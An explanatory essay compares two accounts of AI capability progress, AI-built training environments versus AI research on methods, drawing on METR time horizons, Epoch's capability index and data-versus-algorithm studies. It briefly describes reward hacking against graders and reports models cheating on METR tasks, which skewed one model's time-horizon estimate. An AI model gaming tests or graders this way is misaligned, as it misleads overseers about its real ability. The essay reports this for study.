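# Do AI-Built Training Environments or AI Research on AI Drive Capability Progress?

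## How models are trained and what counts as progress

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights, that takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Current models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, can also run programs and operate a computer, and people call them agents when they do. Each generation has been more capable than the last. One explanation is the automated building of practice tasks for the models, and a competing one is the work that AI systems do on the methods, code and design of their successors.

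### From text to practice

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At every position in the text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, since all of these help with prediction.

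Web text varies in quality, so in mid-training the developer continues the same training on a smaller, better set of selected documents, code, worked mathematics, and synthetic data, which is text that other models have written or rewritten for the purpose. Laboratories draw the line between pretraining and mid-training in different places. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes a general shift from raw web text to material that developers have heavily processed, or had models generate, for particular tasks.

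At this point the model can continue a document but has had no practice at completing tasks. One way to teach it is imitation, in which it learns to reproduce complete solutions produced by a stronger "teacher" model. Developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts and training adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. These attempts take place in training environments, which are task settings with instructions, a state or tools, and a grader that turns the outcome into a reward.

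### A training environment taken apart

Suppose a developer copies an earlier version of an open-source date library, in which adding one month to 31 January crashes the program. The environment built around that bug has these parts.

| Part | In this environment |
|---|---|
| Instructions | A short bug report: adding a month to 31 January should give the last day of February, but it crashes |
| State | The library's files, with every change the model has made so far, on a sealed virtual computer |
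| Tools | A shell, which is a text interface for running commands; through it the model reads files, edits them and runs programs |
| Grader | A program that runs hidden tests, some of which fail on the buggy version while others check that the rest of the library still works |
| Reward | 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 |

In one attempt, the model might list the files, find the function that adds months, reproduce the crash and change four lines. It then runs the tests it can see, finds that its change broke leap years, fixes that and stops. The grader then copies the hidden tests onto the machine and runs them. These tests are hidden because a model that could read them could write code that returns the right answers only for the tested dates. Earning reward by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task is called reward hacking. Hiding the tests makes reward hacking harder but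 not impossible.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, formally defines an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, and a rule for what the agent gets to observe. The process is partially observable because the model sees only the text that its commands return, never the whole state of the machine, so it must choose each action based on everything it has done and observed so far. The model's policy maps that history to the probabilities of the next action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

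A single 0 or 1 at the end then has to change billions of weights. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect and compares the result with that estimate. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a cheaper alternative which the survey also describes, drops the second network. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm gives each attempt an "advantage" relative to the group:

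advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If two attempts out of eight pass the hidden tests, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable, with a cap on how much one update can change the probabilities. If all eight fail, or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A useful environment therefore has to set tasks near the limit of what the model can already do, and that limit rises as the model improves. Li and colleagues make a similar point about fixed datasets, whose difficulty stays the same as the model improves.

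### Optimisers, kernels and architectures

Every stage of training runs on the same machinery, which a developer can improve without touching the data or the tasks.

The optimiser is the rule that changes the weights in response to errors. Each weight has a gradient, which is how fast the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. The simplest optimiser moves every weight a small step against its gradient. Adam, the standard choice for years, also adjusts the size of each weight's step based on its recent gradients. Muon, introduced in 2024, treats the weights of a layer together as a matrix. It averages recent gradients into an update matrix, then makes it approximately orthogonal so that the step has about the same strength in every direction. Without this correction, a few dominant directions make up most of the step, and the weights barely move in weaker directions that may also matter.

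A kernel is a low-level program that carries out one operation on a chip. The choice of kernel can matter a lot for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each token to the earlier ones. A text of 100,000 tokens has about five billion pairs to score, and the model does this many times. A naive kernel writes the whole table of scores to the chip's main memory and reads it back, so much of its running time is spent waiting for memory. FlashAttention, a kernel from 2022, works through the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory beside the processing units and keeps running totals, so it never stores the full table. It produces the same result, apart from rounding, in less time.

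A network's architecture is the set of operations it performs and how they connect. In a mixture-of-experts architecture, many smaller parallel blocks, called experts, replace some of the large blocks that every token passes through. A router sends each token to only a few experts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion of them for any one token. This gives it the capacity of a very large network, with computation per token closer to that of a small one.

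### Effective compute

Researchers compare such different improvements by converting them into a common unit, the computation needed for training. If a new method reaches a given level of capability with a quarter of the computation, its compute multiplier is 4. Epoch AI calls this multiplier a "compute efficiency gain" and multiplies it by the physical training compute to get effective compute. Suppose a laboratory trains its next model on 3 times as many chips for the same length of time, using methods with a multiplier of 4. It then has 3 × 4 = 12 times the effective compute, meaning that the old methods would have needed 12 times the original computation to reach the same capability. A later improvement with a multiplier of 1.5 would bring the total to 18, provided that its benefit does not overlap with the earlier ones.

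Better data, like a better algorithm, reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so the size of a multiplier does not show how much came from each. A faster kernel is harder to classify. It runs more operations per hour of chip time without changing how many operations training requires, so strictly speaking it raises physical compute rather than the multiplier.

The simple calculation also assumes that an improvement multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale, which can be badly wrong. Epoch AI cites an experiment that compared the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A multiplier measured in small experiments may therefore be far too high or too low for a full training run. Public estimates also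 omit RL, because laboratories disclose too little about the compute they spend on it.

### How researchers measure general capability

All of this assumes that "a given level of capability" can be measured. The simplest measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores are concrete, but they depend heavily on the tasks. On Anthropic's release page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the best score in the results table is 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use, and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the top models all score too high for the test to separate them. A developer can also tune a model to a well-known test without improving it much elsewhere.

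The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round saturation. It puts 41 benchmarks on one scale, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains, by using models with scores on several of them to work out which benchmarks are harder. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fits them all together to the observed scores with the formula

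expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope sets how quickly the score changes with capability around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model at 150 should score 72%. WeirdML has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same model should score 59%. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

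In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 when only mathematics benchmarks were counted. On software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, so the order of the two models depends on the mix of tests. *General capability*, an essay from August 2026, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. An apparent acceleration in the ECI could therefore come partly from how the statistical model spaces its points.

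METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to picture. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes in half its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model on each task six times, fits a curve of success rate against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

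A model with a two-hour horizon is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, so the two hours are not how long the model works. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, instead of being even on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

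METR first estimated that models' time horizons doubled every seven months, but the early 2026 post *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time closer to three or four months for models from 2024 onwards. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. As horizons grew, METR's suite had too few long tasks to measure them reliably. METR labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. Cheating by models also makes horizons harder to measure. In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if runs with cheating count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes, but it did not endorse any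 of these estimates.

METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual estimates behind it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take humans through the analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift single horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

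A more serious limitation is that METR's original suite consists of self-contained tasks that a program can score. RL works best on tasks of that kind, so a longer horizon may partly reflect how closely the test resembles the training. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, where models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

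Figures from real workplaces are also lower than the benchmarks would suggest. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the companies' internal data with horizons projected from ECI scores, at an 80% success rate, and found the projections 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Those ratios rest on an extrapolation, not on METR's own measurements. Part of the gap may also arise because METR times people who are new to the project, and an experienced employee would finish the same work sooner. But Epoch AI found a shortfall without converting performance into hours. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work,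 and none met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two models at the top of the ECI.

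## The two accounts stated exactly, with cases that fit both

In the environment account, progress on these measures comes mainly from the automated construction of training environments, while in the research account it comes mainly from AI work on training methods, code and model design. Each account rests on four premises, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

### The environment account

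1. Present training methods learn most of what a good environment rewards.
2. The supply of good environments is the main limit on progress.
3. Models can turn existing data, such as code and records of past work, into environments cheaply.
4. What a model learns this way transfers widely to other tasks, or developers can cover so many tasks that it does not have to.

If present training methods are good enough, a developer who wants a new skill should write tasks that reward it rather than change the algorithm. *Sweatshop data is over*, an essay by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, supports this by comparing two earlier systems. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, used more training compute than OpenAI's GPT-3 but could only play Go. GPT-3 learned from ordinary language and could write essays, translate and program. The two systems also had different architectures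 and training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what they were trained on. Still, no improvement to AlphaGo Zero's architecture would have taught it to write essays from games of Go.

Whether the supply of environments is the main limit on progress depends on what is scarce, and money probably isn't. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that the compute for training on one hard software task costs very roughly $10 to $1,000, and argues that it would make sense to spend a similar amount on building the task. The largest developers could afford to spend $1 billion, which would buy 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each.

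Expertise may be scarcer. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, he describes environments that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Building them takes expert attackers, and there are few to hire. He warns that a company that goes too fast will "just produce slop". This is evidence that good environments are in short supply, but also that models cannot yet make them cheaply.

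Data are most likely to be easy to convert into a training environment when they already contain a way to check the answer. The date-library environment described earlier needed only an old bug and some tests. It relied on the solve-verify asymmetry, meaning that checking the answer was easier than doing the task. The record of a business negotiation contains no such check, so somebody has to decide what counts as a good outcome. The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes agents that speed up every part of this process, including the interview with the human expert, but the expert still takes part.

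The last premise allows two ways to reach general ability, and more of one reduces the need for the other. According to invertedpassion, data companies divide the economy into sectors and sub-sectors until they reach something as specific as cross-border leveraged buyouts, then hire an expert to design tasks for it. If each kind of task needs 100 environments at $10,000 each, $1 billion covers 1,000 kinds. If practice on one kind also teaches nine others, the same money covers 10,000. The environment account could therefore still be true if transfer is weak, but it would depend much more on low costs.

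### The research account

1. Better optimisers, kernels and architectures give large compute multipliers.
2. AI systems can do the research that finds them.
3. The gains improve the next round of research.
4. Experiment compute, the computation spent on testing research ideas, does not block the process.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) argues that AI can do this work because AI research resembles the well-scoped mathematics at which models now excel. Mathematicians want to understand something, and a proof is only part of that, but a laboratory mostly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model for less, which an experiment can settle. Patel also reports the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If other good combinations of known ideas remain undiscovered,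 a system that has read the whole literature and can work without rest should find some of them.

Direct tests are less encouraging. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, gave agents 45 tasks from ten areas of AI R&D, each with a working baseline to improve. The score is the share of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result that the agent closes. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average, 29.7%, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on the pretraining tasks. However, the best possible result can be zero loss, meaning perfect prediction, which no model of natural text can reach, so a discovery worth a lot of money might close only a few per cent of the gap.

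Open-ended research looks harder still. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment that gave agents the research questions from unpublished papers and asked the papers' human authors to grade the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they did not recognise when an approach had failed and they needed to start again. Patel's essay responds to this sort of objection by arguing that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without showing much ability to pose deep questions, and that AI research may need that ability even less than mathematics does.

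An improvement found by AI creates a loop only if it helps the next round of research. A faster kernel does this only if the laboratory uses the saved time for more experiments, or if the model it trains is a better researcher. In a note on the economics of recursive self-improvement, METR (2026) identifies the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in its analysis. A lack of chips could also limit progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that some new algorithms work better at larger scale. If progress ran at half speed whenever training compute stopped growing, the slowdown could plausibly prevent a runaway acceleration.

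All eight premises could be true together. Only the premise that environments are the main limit makes a comparison. If the four research premises are true, AI research produces large and continuing gains, but environments might produce larger ones. To establish that AI research is the main driver, the research account needs another premise comparing the size of the two gains.

### Where the ideas came from

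The research account goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

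The argument leaves open how much better each new machine would be. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill this gap in 2010 with his "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The modern research account needs a similar assumption, but the machine it starts with only has to be good at AI research and can be worse than people at everything else.

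Good's argument treats designing the machine as the only task. In *AI-GAs*, a paper on "AI-generating algorithms", the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) separated three things to automate: architectures, learning algorithms and the generation of learning environments. He thought environments were the least studied and probably the hardest. An agent that plays Go against copies of itself gets steadily tougher opponents, but it won't learn to drive or write poetry that way, so something has to create new environments for it.

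How to reward the inventor isn't obvious, and Clune considered this a key question for the whole programme. General intelligence is difficult to define, and even a good test of it would give no guidance early on. Selecting bacteria by their performance on IQ tests would never produce a person, because every bacterium would score zero. Clune also conceded that the three-way division is rough. For example, a network might be able to rotate and rescale images because its architecture includes an operation for that, because it learned the procedure internally, or because its environment rewarded the skill.

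The claim that environments matter more than algorithms appeared in robotics before it became common among people who train language models. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (Park, Margolis and Agrawal, 2024) observes that engineers usually use a standard RL algorithm with its default settings and spend their effort on the environment, adjusting the rewards, permitted actions, observations and starting positions until the robot can learn. The paper calls this work environment shaping and argues that it is the primary bottleneck.

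Park and colleagues tested this by removing one adjustment at a time, retraining, and scoring each robot in a completely unshaped environment. A simulated hand's score fell from 38,777 to zero when its training reward became sparse, and a simulated humanoid's fell from 7,554 to 67 when it had to set motor torques directly. Some adjustments lowered the score, as the hand reached 141,155 when trained on a single goal. The results show that current algorithms depend heavily on the environment, which is a reason to automate shaping but could equally be a reason to look for algorithms that need less help.

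The RL researchers Silver and Sutton extended the case to AI in general in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that developers had used up most of the high-quality human data, or soon would, and that agents would learn mainly from their own experience. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton expected a learner to outgrow any fixed procedure for generating data, so the source of experience has to improve along with the agent.

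They also thought that existing technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", was already a strong enough foundation, which is close to the environment account's premise about training methods. But they had in mind agents that learn for years from the real world, with rewards such as a user's heart rate or exam results. That is broader than training on the simulated office tasks that laboratories buy by the thousand.

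### Three meanings of "drives"

To say that something drives progress can mean that it contributed the largest share of past gains, that it caused a recent speed-up, or that removing it would slow progress most. The table gives invented figures for one laboratory, in doublings of effective compute.

| Source of gains | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years | Year 2 loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
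| AI-built environments | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| AI research on methods | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 14 | |

Environments made the largest contribution over the two years, 6 doublings out of 14. But they contributed the same amount each year, so they explain none of the speed-up from 6 doublings in the first year to 8 in the second, which came entirely from AI research. Losing new chips would reduce progress the most, because the laboratory also needs them to train in its environments and run its experiments. In this example, a freeze on new chips would remove the 2 doublings they supply directly and 2 more from each of the other rows.

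The last column depends on what would replace the missing factor. Here, people could build enough environments by hand to recover 2 of the 3 doublings. If they could recover none, losing AI-built environments would reduce progress more than losing AI research, even though the laboratory's history would be the same. Redwood Research uses this type of reasoning about real progress. It credits better environments with a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, but argues that the effort behind them would otherwise have gone into work that was not much less productive.

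Evidence for one meaning is easy to mistake for evidence for another. Patel cites METR's finding that Anthropic's use of AI probably explains most of a recent acceleration there. That finding is about the speed-up and leaves open what produced most of the progress before it. Cunningham quotes a milestone from the researcher Ajeya Cotra that uses a removal test, under which a field reaches "parity" when taking away the AIs would slow it more than taking away all the people. Parity in AI research would be momentous, but it would not settle this dispute, because the AIs in question build environments as well as kernels.

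### Hard cases

Suppose an agent writes a program that searches code repositories and turns every old bug into a practice task. The resulting model is better because it had more tasks to practise on, which fits the environment account. But the agent has also done AI research, and the program will go on producing tasks. Redwood Research counts better ways of making environments as algorithmic progress because they get more out of both the environment budget and the training compute. It expects these gains to carry over to models several years later less well than other algorithmic progress does.

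In another case, an AI writes a kernel that doubles the speed of the physics simulator in which a robot learns to walk. If a training run used to take ten days, eight for simulation and two for updating the weights, it now takes six, so ten days allow 1.67 times as much practice. The credit seems to belong to research, since no task has changed, but the extra practice would teach the robot nothing if it had already mastered every task. The kernel is valuable only because there are hard environments to run, and it makes those environments more valuable, so any division of the credit between them is a convention.

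Training tasks matter even when an AI invents a better RL algorithm, which looks like the clearest example of the research account. The AI has to choose between candidate algorithms by training models with them on some set of tasks, and a narrow set might select an algorithm that works only on similar tasks. Clune noted that when researchers learn the learning algorithm instead of designing it, their burden moves to designing environments.

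This case is also a test of the environment account. If the new algorithm produces a much more capable model with the same environments and compute, then the old one was not learning most of what those environments rewarded, which would contradict a premise of the account. A small gain would support that premise.

### How much of the dispute is about words

Building environments is part of AI R&D, so the environment account is a version of the research account if "AI research" is read broadly, as many writers do. Yi and Gosai include choosing training data and building evaluators among the skills that RSI Bench tests. Wen's survey in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats generated training data, program revision and automated experiments as parts of the same process. Redwood Research thinks that AIs making their own environments could accelerate progress through the same sort of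 mechanism as AIs automating research. Someone who says that AI is already improving itself and someone who says that it is only generating practice tasks may therefore be describing the same work.

Others would argue that compute drives both. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry analysis, reports that OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models on the same base model, GPT-4o, and attributes 18 months of gains to post-training and more RL compute. More chips allow more attempts at each task, more model-written tasks and more experiments. Transformer cites research finding that most R&D compute goes to producing data and internal research, and only a minority to final training runs. But RL compute is useless without tasks to train on, and we can't tell from OpenAI's record what the same chips would have achieved with the old environments. The compute view explains why both processes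 sped up together, but not which use of the next thousand chips would add more capability.

A laboratory could investigate that question with four training runs on equal compute: one with old methods and old environments, one with only the methods updated, one with only the environments updated, and one with both updated. The second and third runs would show which change does more alone, and the fourth would show how much of the gain depends on having both.

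Another factual question is how widely each kind of improvement generalises. Forethought argues that trained networks generalise badly but learning algorithms generalise well. AlphaZero, for example, can learn either chess or Go, but a network it has trained on chess cannot play Go. If this is right, new environments should mainly improve the skills they cover, while a better learning algorithm should help with almost anything the model is later trained on. If training in one environment also improved skills in many others, better algorithms would lose much of that advantage.

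The supply of environments could determine when AI-led research takes off, even if that research drives progress from then on. Forethought accepts that if RL continues to generalise poorly, automating AI R&D may require environments for most parts of the research workflow, and there is far less data on good research judgement than on code. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, goes further in an interview with Transformer, arguing that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run, and that collecting it would take months or years.

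## What past gains came from: compute, data or algorithms

AI systems have only recently begun to build environments and do research on any scale, so most past progress came from people's work. Even so, automating the production of training material looks promising if better material produced most of the gains, and automating research looks promising if better methods did. To find out which did, researchers first have to remove the effect of growth in computing power.

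### Compute and what is left over

Researchers usually start with released models whose training compute and test scores they know or can estimate, then fit a curve showing how scores rise with compute. Later models tend to lie above the curve for earlier ones, and the size of the gap gives a compute multiplier. Researchers usually call this gap "algorithmic progress", although the method shows only that compute does not explain it.

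Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. With y as a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, they fitted

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + residual

The 0.79 means that ten times the compute takes a model from 50% to about 69%. The period term covers improvements shared across the field, which over the sample had the same effect as using 7.5 times the compute. The training compute of the best-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold. That is 3.7 tenfold increases from compute, compared with the equivalent of 0.9 from shared progress. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

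The result is different for models trained with little compute. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold, due to both shared progress and the developers' own techniques. The regression combines those techniques, which include private datasets, teacher models, fine-tuning and engineering, into one developer term, so it cannot separate the effect of a better corpus from that of a better optimiser. It also calculates compute from the number of weights and the amount of training text, which leaves out the compute used for RL.

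Annual growth rates suggest a more even split. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold. Multiplied together, these rates imply that effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year, with compute supplying 70% of the doublings at the low end and 47% at the high end. The report also lists datasets, which grow 2.5-fold a year, as an input, but the compute figure already includes the extra text, because training compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Of the gains from data, only those from better text belong in the share not supplied by compute.

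The remainder is very uncertain. Epoch AI collected estimates with central values from 3-fold to 20-fold a year, and its own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Some of the methods are fragile. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that fivefold gain in a month would be a 244-million-fold improvement. Many of the estimates also assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, and one critic calculated that dropping this assumption could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

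Even the best guess, a 10-fold gain in efficiency each year, is hard to explain. It implies a million-fold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet Epoch AI points out that the two designs are not very different. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace an older estimate, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, to individual inventions.

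### Why the order of the changes matters

If data and model design interact, there may be no single correct way to divide the remainder between them. Suppose a developer measures the compute multiplier of each combination of an old or new model design with an old or new corpus. These figures are invented.

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old design | 1× | 4× |
| New design | 2× | 32× |

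If the developer changes the design first, the design gets credit for one doubling, from 1 to 2, and the data for four, from 2 to 32, so the data account for 80% of the progress. If the developer changes the data first, the data get credit for two doublings, from 1 to 4, and the design for three, from 4 to 32, so the data's share falls to 40%. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the new design is much more useful with the new data. For example, the new corpus might contain long documents that the old design could not process in one piece.

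A common solution is to average each factor's contribution over all possible orders, which gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain. Mertens and colleagues use it to divide up the differences between models. In the example, the Shapley value credits the design with two doublings and the data with three. The average shares credit fairly, but it does not predict what happens when one factor is missing. Removing the new data from the finished system would lose four doublings, and removing the new design would lose three. These losses add up to seven doublings, though the total gain was five.

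### Seven model designs on seven corpora

Patel and Han produced a real version of this table in 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and differ in architecture, optimiser, initial weights and training schedule. The earliest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, comes from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model.

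Patel and Han trained combinations of these from scratch at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations, which are tiny by the laboratories' standards. They looked for the best network size at each budget and used the same tokeniser and maximum text length in every run. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because comparing prediction error would give an advantage to models tested on text like their own training corpus.

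At the largest budget, six years of better data improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and six years of better model recipes as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two researchers also trained all 49 combinations of model recipe and data once each, at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations. A formula that adds a model effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, and they concluded that the gains from data and model recipes are mostly independent.

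In compute terms, though, the gains overlap a good deal. Patel and Han measured the combined gain from replacing the 2019 recipe and corpus with the 2025 ones at 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44. The order in which the recipe and corpus are swapped therefore matters here too.

| Order | Gain credited to data | Gain credited to model recipe |
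|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12× | 1.25× |
| Model recipe first | 4× | 3.7× |

Data account for much more of the gain than the model recipe in one order, and about the same amount in the other. Given the error on the joint figure, the model recipe could account for slightly more in the second order.

How well a dataset scores depends on the test. The Pile, a corpus that mixes web text with medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than the older and smaller OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to the benchmarks, which consist of questions in ordinary English prose, where knowing about patents helps little. A programming test might have reversed the order.

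They also warn against concluding from their result that model research hardly mattered between 2019 and 2024. Much of that research made larger training runs possible. As networks grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out and training slows. Many of the period's important inventions, such as better placement of normalisation steps and FlashAttention, removed one of these obstacles. Most of these obstacles don't arise in experiments that stop at 10¹⁹ operations. Data quality may also matter less for large models, because they have more capacity to spare for low-quality text than small ones do, and because aggressive filtering leaves so little text that a large model has to train on it dozens of times.

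The result is encouraging for the environment account but indirect, because it concerns selecting from a finite stock of existing web pages, while the account is about making new tasks. An automated researcher could also learn to select pages by trial and error, testing each filter by training a small model on the pages it keeps.

### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

The researcher Beren Millidge had proposed a similar experiment in 2025 and predicted that data would matter more. Epoch AI considers his argument the best one for the view that most of what people call algorithmic progress is data progress.

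Millidge argued from experience in the field that few purely algorithmic changes had made a large difference in the preceding years. The largest were RL on tasks with checkable answers and mid-training, and both depend heavily on having the right data. His main example compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. They have nearly the same architecture and training set-up, but Qwen3 is vastly better. It was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering data, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Spending on data was further evidence of its importance. Two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each earned about $1 billion a year, largely from AI laboratories.

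He compared the trend to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. A child drilled for an exam will beat an equally gifted child who has never seen one, but may be worse at everything the exam leaves out. Similarly, Llama 2 probably knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. On this view, the gains are real but mostly limited to what developers targeted. That supports the environment account's claim about what drives progress, but counts against the wide transfer its proponents hope for.

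Qwen3's dataset is larger than Llama 2's as well as better, which weakens the comparison between them. More text means more training compute, so part of the difference comes from scale. Synthetic data also make it harder to separate data from compute, because when one model generates another's training data, some of the "data progress" comes from compute used earlier. DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute, but this apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

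A more direct objection is that the 22,000-fold figure measures error in predicting text, which exam-style material shouldn't do much to reduce. Epoch AI also notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. It concludes that better data explain a large part of the remainder but doubts that they explain all of it. Millidge himself thought that algorithms were starting to matter more, citing DeepSeek's new form of attention and the Muon optimiser.

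### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues kept the data fixed and studied only methods. They replaced one component at a time in a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, usually with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error.

| Component | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps signals in a stable range | Before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
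| Optimiser | AdamW instead of plain gradient steps with momentum | 1.67× |
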